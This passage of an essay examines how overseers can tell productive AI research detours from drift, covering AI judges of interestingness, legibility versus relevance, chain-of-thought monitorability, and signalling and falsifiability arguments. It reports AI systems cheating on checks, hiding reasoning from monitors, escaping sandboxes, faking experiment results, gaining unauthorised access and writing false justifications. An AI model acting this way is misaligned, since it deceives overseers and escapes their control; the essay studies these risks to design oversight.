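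The models also bred a rough skull. Changing single weights in its network altered the picture fairly smoothly, unlike in the gradient-trained copy of the original Skull. But changing a single weight never opened the mouth or closed an eye, as it could in the version people bred. Selecting pictures that a model judges interesting may therefore preserve some of the benefits of having people choose.

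### Do models share researchers' taste?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

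The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Guessing would give 50% on average, but if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score may not be pure luck, since it rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned for longer. None of the other 18 models did clearly better or worse than guessing.

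The human figure should also be read with caution, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. For many pairs, there was hardly any shared taste for a model to match. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

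One of the models' mistakes is directly relevant to drift. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions were not to focus on how well it did so. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see the question, because they tended to favour the more direct answer. Hiding the question removed this bias and raised the average of five leading models on these pairs from 29% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing.

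This bias is a form of goal distance. If the battery laboratory shows a model its original question next to the graph theorem and asks whether the theorem is interesting, the model's answer may depend mostly on whether the theorem is about batteries. The laboratory could hide its original question, but then the model wouldn't know whose interests matter.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but were only weakly related to the models' own overall choices. So a narrow question may get more useful information from a model than a general one. Researchers would need to test this on new proposals, because the pattern comes from only 92 pairs.

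Other tests define research taste differently. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The leading models of the time did badly, though the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals that reviewers had scored for soundness. But a proposal can be sound without being interesting, since a thousand trivial variants of one battery compound could all be sound.

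*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a more favourable result. Claude models suggested the next step in a research project, and Opus 4.7's suggestion was judged better than the human's in 50% of cases, and Mythos's in 60%. However, the judge was another Claude, which could see how the work had turned out. The test also seems to have started from points just before a detour, where the human's choice was likely to look bad in hindsight. A detour whose value appeared only years later would have counted as a mistake.

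### Making the signal usable

Suppose a model rates 60% of drifting projects and 40% of productive detours as uninteresting. An "uninteresting" rating then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability of drift from 10% to only 14%. If the rates were 77% and 23%, the probability would rise to 27%. These rates are based on agreement figures from *TASTE*, which measured something else, so they give only a rough idea of what a judge might add.

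An AI judge becomes less reliable when a search selects the ideas that the judge rates highest. Suppose each rating is the sum of how interesting an idea really is and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a system generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest rating, on average half of that idea's lead over the others is error. Selecting by rating still helps, because the chosen idea is better than most, but by much less than its rating suggests.

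This is a mild case of over-optimisation, in which a search increasingly finds a judge's mistakes instead of what the judge was meant to find. The soda cans and grey patterns were more serious because the errors weren't random. Every agent used the same model, so they could all make the same mistake and build on one another's results.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues predicted that any model of interestingness would show faults once a system optimised against it, and suggested retraining it on fresh human judgements as often as necessary. Those judgements should cover recent work, especially work the model rated highly, because a search is most likely to have found the model's weaknesses there. People should rate the work without seeing the model's ratings.

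Measuring how well the judge agrees with people takes more than a handful of labels. With 20 pairs, the measured agreement could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, and even with 92 pairs the margin is about 10 points. *TASTE* suggests that letting people discuss their disagreements makes each label more useful. Strongly confident judgements agreed with those of other researchers 68% of the time after discussion, up from 59% before.

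The judge also has to be independent of the system it judges. A model from another company may not be, since the 19 models in *TASTE* came from eight developers and most shared the bias towards direct answers. A better test of independence is whether two judges make the same mistakes on work that people have already rated. If they do, their agreement provides little extra evidence.

To detect over-optimisation, a laboratory can keep a second judge whose ratings never affect what the system does next or how it is trained. If the first judge's ratings keep rising while the second judge's and people's ratings stay flat, the system is probably exploiting the first judge. The laboratory can also include near-copies of old results, since a judge that gives them full marks isn't measuring novelty. Earle and colleagues suggest having a model caption the same image several times. If the captions differ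 widely, the model may be describing a subject that isn't there.

These checks matter even if models become more honest. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from security company Gray Swan's benchmark of how often AI agents cheat to pass a check. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated in more than 10%. But an agent can mislead a judge of interest without cheating. The Picbreeder agents published grey patterns while roughly following their instructions.

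Before relying on a model's rating of the system's graph theorem, the battery laboratory could ask a graph theorist for ten results that specialists value and ten that are correct but trivial. It could then remove the names and have the model rate all twenty. If the ratings don't separate the two groups, the laboratory should disregard the model's rating of the system's theorem. The valued results should be recent or little known, because a model's ratings of famous theorems may only reflect what people wrote about them in its training data.

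## Is work that people can follow the same as work that matters to them?

If the battery laboratory asks whether the graph theorem is interesting, a graph theorist may say yes because the proof is clear, while a chemist may say no because the theorem has nothing to do with batteries. The graph theorist is judging its legibility, while the chemist is judging its relevance, meaning whether the theorem makes a difference to something people have reason to care about. Drift is a loss of relevance, so a monitor that measures legibility may be checking the wrong thing.

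Real cases fill all four combinations:

| | Matters to people | Of little use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to follow** | A short counterexample to an 87-year-old conjecture in algebra | An AI-written paper that announced an energy-efficient algorithm after saving one second of training |
| **Hard to follow** | The AI refutation of a central hypothesis in computer science | A failed proof that some logic problems require exhaustive search |

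The counterexample concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Under the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can always work out the input from the output. In a newsletter, Jake describes a map that Claude Fable 5 produced in July 2026. Its determinant is always −2, yet three different inputs give the same output. Anyone who knows enough algebra can check this, but the check doesn't explain how the model found the map.

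Beel and colleagues used Sakana's AI Scientist to generate the energy paper, in which training took 115 seconds instead of 116. Anyone can follow that comparison, but saving one second hardly helps people who want to use less energy.

The failed proof appeared in a computer science journal. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) point out that the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about every possible algorithm for the problem. Presumably the journal's reviewers missed this, which suggests the argument was hard to follow. Here the difficulty came from a fault in the work, so illegibility is sometimes a sign that the work is flawed.

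### A proof that few people could read

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver looks for values of n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is some fixed fraction. Researchers then used this assumption in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard too.

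On October 16, 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster method. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI verified the proof a day later in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH. People could therefore know the hypothesis was false before they could follow the proof.

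GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three researchers spent ten days making the proof more readable before OpenAI released it. Their work made the result easier to follow but didn't change its relevance.

Theorists could use it immediately, because they needed to know what would happen to the results that assumed ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption can support many of the same results. This assumption rules out only methods whose exponent is at most n to some power below 1, such as n^0.99. Since n/√log n eventually grows faster than n^0.99, the new algorithm does not contradict it.

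Very little has changed for people who design computer chips. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, a number with about 1,800 digits. Impagliazzo himself said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he expects almost no one to be affected immediately. The refutation belongs in the "matters to people" column because it matters to theorists.

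### The same work with a different observer

Legibility also depends on the observer, as does learnability, the condition that an observer predicts later artifacts better after seeing more of a system's history. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student could find the designs novel and learn the principles behind them, so the system is open-ended for the student. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find the designs novel but could never learn those principles, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, which would understand every design but might find none of them new.

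The observer also chooses which features to predict. Suppose that people at the battery laboratory try to predict something about a theorem that the system will prove in week six. The invented figures show how often they would be wrong after reading one week of notes and after reading four:

| Observer | What they predict about the theorem | Wrong after one week | Wrong after four weeks | Learnable? |
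|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph theorist | Which property it establishes | 70% | 40% | Yes |
| Chemist | Which property it establishes | 95% | 95% | No |
| Chemist | Whether it covers the graphs of real crystals | 50% | 20% | Yes |

The table doesn't show whether anyone benefits. The chemist in the last row may be getting better at predicting that the theorem will cover no crystal. In that case the system would be learnable, but the chemist would have learned that it has drifted.

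Sheth and colleagues make the same point formally. They have to add a separate loss for how well an artifact fits human values, and they say this loss cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. Learnability also doesn't guarantee legibility, because a reader may correctly predict that the next theorem will generalise the last one without following either proof.

Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers. That excludes the mouse and the alien, but the graph theorist and the chemist are both human, so the laboratory still has to decide whose understanding it needs.

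### Mistaking one for the other

A monitor that treats work people can't follow as irrelevant would have flagged the ETH proof. It would also have approved a thousand trivial variants of one battery compound, because any chemist can follow them.

Illegibility could be evidence against drift. Suppose that 10% of projects are drifting and the rest are productive detours, 40% of which are hard to follow. If 60% of drifting projects are hard to follow, finding that a project is hard to follow raises the probability that it is drifting from 10% to 14%. But agents can also drift towards easier questions, as Du and Chung warned, and work on those is probably easier to follow. If only 20% of drifting projects are hard to follow, the same finding lowers the probability to 5%. Nobody has measured these rates, so an overseer can't yet tell whether illegibility makes drift more or less likely.

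People also can't always follow a result that answers a question they asked. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Specialists had spent years on many of these problems, but Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Anyone who judged the release only by its relevance would have overestimated how much of it mathematicians were ready to build on. Impagliazzo says in the same interview that the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution.

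Confusing work that people can follow with work that matters to them can also lead to the wrong remedy. If the graph theorem doesn't apply to any crystal, asking the system for a clearer explanation won't make it useful. If it does apply but the chemists can't understand it, they need an explanation, and sending the system back to screening compounds would waste the result.

### Measuring them separately

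The laboratory can measure legibility by what people can do after studying a result for a fixed time. For example, it could give one group of mathematicians the full proof of the graph theorem and another group only the statement. After a day, both groups would predict which of ten versions of the theorem, each with one assumption changed, still hold. If the first group gets eight right on average and the second gets five, reading the proof has taught the first group something about why the theorem is true.

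*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies a similar test to a model's written reasoning. It measures how much the reasoning helps a person or another model predict the first model's answers to related questions.

People should also be able to explain a result and reuse parts of it. Aaronson writes that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain systems of equations are hard to solve even approximately. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. After studying it with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave talks that set out a "mental map" of the proof. She also identified parts that may be useful elsewhere, including a probability bound.

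By those tests the proof is legible, but only to specialists who can spend several weeks on it. The laboratory should therefore record how long its readers took and how much help they had from AI.

In some fields, reuse can be seen directly in people's performance. Hughes and colleagues note that people have improved their results against AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, by studying how it plays.

Relevance needs a different test, which is whether the result changes the answer to a question people have asked. Theorists had asked whether 3-SAT needs exponential time, and many would have answered "probably". Refuting ETH changed the answer to "no". A chip designer who asked whether today's circuits could be checked faster would still get the same answer as before. The battery laboratory might ask which known crystals conduct ions best, and see whether the theorem changes the ranking.

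People have to write down the questions before they see the result, because any finished result answers some question. A proof, for example, answers whether its theorem is true. The questions should also come from the people the system serves, since the system could otherwise generate questions that suit its own work.

A theorem that changes no answers today may still be a stepping stone, so failing this test doesn't establish drift.

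### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Overseers can also look for drift in a system's account of what it is doing. Language models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the battery system had a good reason for turning crystals into graphs, an overseer would probably look for it there, but this record is becoming less complete.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would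 take the same student about six minutes.

AISI found that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's tests show a similar change. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter what it wrote in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

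The Russian business magazine Инк describes a study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI researchers found that newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers link this to growing capabilities, but also to design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power. In some of their tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

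All this weakens any drift signal that depends on what a system leaves out. Suppose the laboratory searches the system's reasoning for a sentence that connects the graph work with batteries. At first, the sentence is missing from 80% of drifting projects and 20% of productive detours, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of drift from 10% to 31%.

If the system does half of this reasoning without writing it down, the sentence appears in only 40% of productive detours and 10% of drifting projects. Its absence now has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of drift to just 14%. Finding the sentence is as reassuring as before, provided the system didn't write it to satisfy the monitor, but the monitor finds it half as often.

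Reading more of a model's reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or say how many records were involved. In other tests, seeing the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

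Watching only actions also has limits. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs.

Developers can counter the loss of readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored readability in models where earlier training had damaged it, and improved it in other models. *Efficient Reasoning Training* found that training models to reason more briefly usually made their reasoning a worse guide to their other answers, but the models still mostly revealed when something had improperly influenced an answer.

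*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases, from experiments on four models, where the model needed the written steps to reach its answer but the text still failed to inform a monitor. This casts doubt on the hope that hard research problems will force a system to write its reasoning down.

The battery laboratory can still test the theorems on real crystals and in its screening program, because neither check depends on the system's explanations. If it also wants its monitor to read the system's reasoning, it should first test the monitor with and without that reasoning on old projects that people have already judged, to see which version makes fewer mistakes.

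## Could a misaligned system pass off its own aims as exploration?

Suppose a reviewer asks the battery system why it has spent a month on graphs, and it replies that the theorems may prove useful later. A system on a productive detour could honestly give that answer. A system that had drifted without any hidden aim could give it too. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could also give it to keep its computing budget while it worked towards something else. Reviewers who accept the answer would let all three continue.

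The concern that a misaligned system could deliberately pass off its own aims as exploration is theoretical. It still deserves attention because reviewers who accept the stepping-stone argument already expect good work to look irrelevant, so they are unlikely to question the system's claim that it is exploring.

### A reason that costs nothing to give

Funders have the same problem with human researchers. A researcher usually knows more than the funder about what a project is really for and how likely it is to work, and can describe a hopeless project as enthusiastically as a good one. Economists call this a problem of hidden information.

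In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used the job market to show when an action can reveal what a statement can't. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. Suppose graduates earn an extra $40,000 over their careers, and a degree costs able applicants $20,000 in fees and effort and less able ones $60,000. Only able applicants will then get a degree, so it reveals their ability even if the course taught them nothing. If a degree cost everyone $10,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

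Evidence therefore separates honest senders from dishonest ones when:

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

"This may prove useful later" fails this test because drifting and productive systems both give up practically nothing by saying it. If both are equally likely to give this reason, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change a reviewer's mind.

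A longer justification may be little better, since language models can write those easily too. Exame describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints in the questions. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. The experiment dates from 2025, but newer models can presumably write justifications at least as easily.

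Instead of paying tuition, an AI system gives up some of its limited computing power and time, since whatever it uses to satisfy reviewers is unavailable for other aims. It also can't produce some evidence unless its work is as good as it claims.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

The laboratory could ask the system to use its theorems to predict something that nobody has measured yet. For example, the laboratory could pick ten pairs of untested crystals and have the system record which crystal in each pair it predicts will conduct ions better, before a chemist measures them. If passing requires at least nine correct predictions, a system that guesses will pass about 1% of the time, while a system whose theorems have yielded a rule that is right 85% of the time will pass 54% of the time.

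If a drifting system can only guess and a productive one already has such a rule, a pass lowers the probability of drift from 10% to 0.2%, and a failure raises it to 19%. These assumptions may overstate how informative the test is. A drifting system may know enough ordinary chemistry to get 70% of pairs right. It would then pass 15% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability of drift only to 3%. Choosing pairs that the old screening program can't tell apart would reduce this problem. A productive detour may also fail the test because it hasn't yielded a rule yet.

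The laboratory needs a record of every prediction, stored where the system can't edit it. Otherwise, a system that guesses on 100 such sets of predictions, and has about a 66% chance of passing at least one, could report only the one it passed.

Reuse is hard to fake because a project that builds on the graph theorems uses its own computing and staff time, and wastes both if the theorems don't help. But this protection disappears if copies of the battery system also run the other projects, since copies with the same aims could adopt one another's results just to make them look useful.

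Replication tests whether a result is real. A second system gets the question and raw data, but not the first system's explanation, and repeats the work. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research task where this might have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. In one run, it altered files to make an experiment appear to work, although it hadn't applied the intended intervention. An independent system that did apply it could have exposed the difference. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures, so the numbers don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

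The second system's mistakes need to be independent of the first's, as with AI judges of interestingness. The UK AI Security Institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of the models it was testing. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

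None of this evidence reveals a motive. Checking a proof does not show why it was written, and a system with other aims could produce a good screening rule just to keep its budget. Even then, the laboratory would have the rule, and the system would have used up computing to produce it. Evidence that takes substantial computing to produce is therefore better at showing that the laboratory is getting something for its money than at showing the system's aims.

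### Exploring ideas and acquiring access

So far, the battery system has asked only for time to work on graphs. It could now ask for a larger share of the laboratory's computers, a password to the purchasing system, or a say in how the laboratory judges its projects, again arguing that these may prove useful later.

The stepping-stone argument doesn't support these requests. Its evidence concerns which artifacts a search should keep and build on. In the maze experiments, novelty search got no more robots than the goal-directed search. A Picbreeder user who published a picture of a donut gained no control over anyone else's pictures.

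Money, computing power and passwords are useful for almost any aim, good or bad, so the chance that they will be useful later is a particularly poor reason to grant them. A system doing honest research may well need more computing power, but it can usually name the calculation it needs to run, and the research loses little if the extra access expires when the calculation is done. Granting access is also riskier than keeping an unused theorem in the archive indefinitely, because a misused password can do damage that no later discovery will repair.

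It is also easier to establish whether a system has gained access than whether a theorem will be useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search had missed one of them because it overlooked a set of transcripts, so even this kind of check depends on complete records.

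Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of these incidents, and a similar one in British government tests, partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A measure of goal distance would probably have missed the problem, because the models were working on their assigned task. The laboratory therefore needs separate access rules that apply whether or not the work looks relevant.

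A list of forbidden actions may not be enough. In another Anthropic test, which Exame also describes, the instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but not submitting forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 then sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It is probably safer to list what an exploring system may use and refuse everything else by default.

### When penalties change the description

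If a laboratory guards against disguised aims by penalising any work that looks irrelevant, it could teach even a system with no hidden aims to describe its work misleadingly.

Google saw something similar when it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who checked only the written reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

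Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also avoids using its monitors' outputs as a training signal, according to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In thezvi's view, such strategies have so far avoided seriously damaging the monitoring of written reasoning, but indirect pressure may be one reason that monitoring is getting harder.

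The Google run concerned shortcuts, so it is only indirect evidence about research that looks irrelevant. But there is a general reason to expect the same effect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and loses some of it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays when:

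extra reward > probability of detection × penalty

If breaking a rule earns an agent an extra reward of 10, and detection carries a penalty of 30, a 25% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 7.5, so the agent gains on average by breaking the rule. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, it loses on average. However, Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor.

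The same analysis suggests that training can encourage motivated reasoning, in which an agent finds reasons for what its incentives already favour, even when the reward isn't directly based on the reasoning. A system could therefore learn to write "this may prove useful later" without planning to deceive.

If the laboratory penalises apparent irrelevance, the battery system can avoid the penalty by abandoning the graph work or by adding a sentence about ion transport to its notes. The sentence is far cheaper. The effect on the monitor depends on which systems learn to do this. Suppose again that 10% of systems are drifting and the rest are on productive detours:

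| What the penalty teaches | Drifting systems flagged | Productive detours flagged | Probability of drift after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| Both kinds reword their notes | 9% | 2% | 33% |
| Mainly drifting systems reword their notes | 10% | 20% | 5% |

In the second row, a flag is as strong a sign of drift as before, but the monitor misses most of the drifting systems it used to catch. In the third row, a flag is evidence against drift, because the systems that still look irrelevant are mostly those that describe their work plainly. A laboratory that stopped flagged projects would then remove its more honest systems. The penalty could also work as intended and push systems back towards obvious topics, but the laboratory would then lose productive detours.

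A better rule would let the system label a line of work "no known use yet" without losing its budget, but treat a false claim of relevance as a serious fault. If the notes claim that a theorem covers real crystals, a chemist and a mathematician can check. The system would then risk more by making a false claim than by admitting that it knows of no use. A system with other aims could still use the label, so the label should let it keep working on ideas but not give it more computing power or access.

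### How far can current evidence rule out misalignment?

The right balance between these dangers depends partly on how likely a system is to be misaligned. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

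One of the most detailed attempts, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely in the models it covers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

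METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says there were no redactions and its conclusions didn't change.

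Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if models can recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among its report's limitations. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. The range was 4.6% to 23.5% for the episodes examined from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. Suspecting a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but Baum argues that agents that can tell the two situations apart can learn to follow safety rules in alignment training but not elsewhere.

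The battery laboratory therefore can't treat a developer's alignment tests as proof that its system has no other aims. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low also weakens as models improve, so the laboratory should reconsider what the system may access whenever it upgrades the model, even if the graph work hasn't changed.

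## Can tolerance of apparent irrelevance ever be proved wrong?

Even when "this may prove useful later" is said honestly, nothing that happens afterwards can prove it false. If nobody has used the graph theorem after 50 years, somebody may still use it in the 51st. Researchers did not widely cite Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, for example, until more than a century after it was published.

### A claim that no record contradicts

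The sentence is an existential claim, meaning a claim that something exists, or may exist, without specifying where or when. "There is a black swan somewhere" is also an existential claim. Finding one black swan would prove it, but we can't disprove it by counting white swans, because there may be a black one on the next lake. To disprove the claim about the theorem, an overseer would have to check every future project that might use the theorem.

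The claim may well be true, but it is a poor basis for a laboratory's policy. If the policy is to continue any line of work that may still become a stepping stone, the laboratory will never have grounds to stop one, because every line meets that condition, even making a thousand trivial variants of one battery compound.

Evidence can still make an existential claim less likely. Suppose 20% of lines like the graph work eventually lead to something people use, and half of the remaining successes arrive each year. A line that has produced nothing after five years then has only a 0.8% chance of ever succeeding. But if half of the successes take 50 years to arrive, the chance after five years is still 19%. A defender who never says how long success should take can therefore explain away any failure.

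### A version that can fail

A defender of tolerance can make the claim testable by adding a success rate and a deadline. For example, they could predict that at least 10% of research lines that look irrelevant will produce something an outside team uses within two years. The graph work alone can't refute this prediction, since it allows nine in ten lines to fail, but enough failures across a whole portfolio of research can.

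A group of laboratories could pick 50 such lines before anyone knows how they will turn out, and agree to give up the claim if no more than one succeeds. If the claim is true, there is about a 3% chance that they will wrongly give it up. If the real share is only 2%, there is a 74% chance that they will correctly give it up. Twenty lines would be too few, because even if the claim were true, there would be a 12% chance that all 20 failed. These figures assume that the lines succeed or fail independently, so they would not apply to 50 offshoots of one graph theorem.

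Li, Azoulay and Sampat's study of US health research grants came close to such a test. Private-sector patents cited research from grants that mentioned no disease almost as often as research from grants that did, which gives the tolerant view some support. A much lower rate would have counted against it. But the study covered research by people that had already passed expert review.

A defender may object to counting successes, because one great discovery can justify a thousand failures. That may be right, but it makes the claim much harder to test. If only one line of research in 1,000 needs to succeed, about 3,000 would have to fail without a single success before bad luck became an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 5%), and few laboratories will ever run that many.

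A good result for the portfolio also wouldn't show that the graph work will succeed. It would justify giving such work a chance, but the laboratory would still need a way to judge the graph work as it goes along.

### Predicting new facts

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute about when scientists should give up a theory. Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if its supporters say in advance what observation would make them abandon it. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) objected that good scientists are more stubborn than this. For example, physicists kept Newton's theory of gravitation even though it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion when he published it.

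Lakatos therefore judges a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of ideas. Supporters protect the core by changing the assumptions around it. In the battery case, the core might be that the pattern of ion jumps largely determines how well a crystal conducts. If a crystal chosen using the theorems conducts badly, the system can attribute the result to impurities in the sample and keep the core.

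Lakatos allows this if the changed theory also predicts a novel fact, one that seemed improbable or impossible given earlier knowledge. A programme is progressive if its changed theories keep predicting novel facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain what people already know, or if the new predictions fail. Blaming impurities would be progressive if it led the system to predict that a purified sample would conduct ten times better, and a chemist confirmed this.

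On this view, predicting more of the same doesn't count as progress. Examples would be predicting another white swan after seeing one or, for the battery system, predicting that a close relative of a good conductor also conducts well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes Elie Zahar's later amendment to Lakatos's account, under which an already known fact supports a programme if nobody designed the core to explain it. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, but he had built the theory to solve other problems, so the oddity still counts as support. By the same reasoning, the laboratory could test the theorems on old measurements, provided the system had never had access to them.

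Theorems create another problem, because a proof in pure mathematics doesn't predict any measurement. Lakatos met this problem when he assessed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic, which set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each problem Carnap solved raised new ones, so the work looked busy and successful to its supporters while it moved further from its original aim. In Lakatos's view, it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

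In Lakatos's view, a programme may leave its original problem if it solves a more interesting one. It degenerates when it solves only less interesting problems or, in the extreme case, only problems it created itself. This is close to the distinction between a productive detour and drift. It applies to the graph work even before the theorems predict anything about crystals, though someone still has to judge which problems are interesting.

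### The trouble with time limits

Lakatos wanted to give young programmes time. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos's leniency undermined the whole standard.

Feyerabend argues in *Consolations for the Specialist* that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. Lakatos's standard therefore never requires anyone to abandon a programme unless it sets a time limit. But a time limit may end a programme just before it recovers. "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend asks. Lakatos had made the same complaint about Popper.

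An assessment that Lakatos encouraged shows the danger of dismissing a research programme too early. In 1974, Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining group differences in intelligence test scores by environment was degenerating, compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that later generations were scoring far higher than earlier generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain those differences, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

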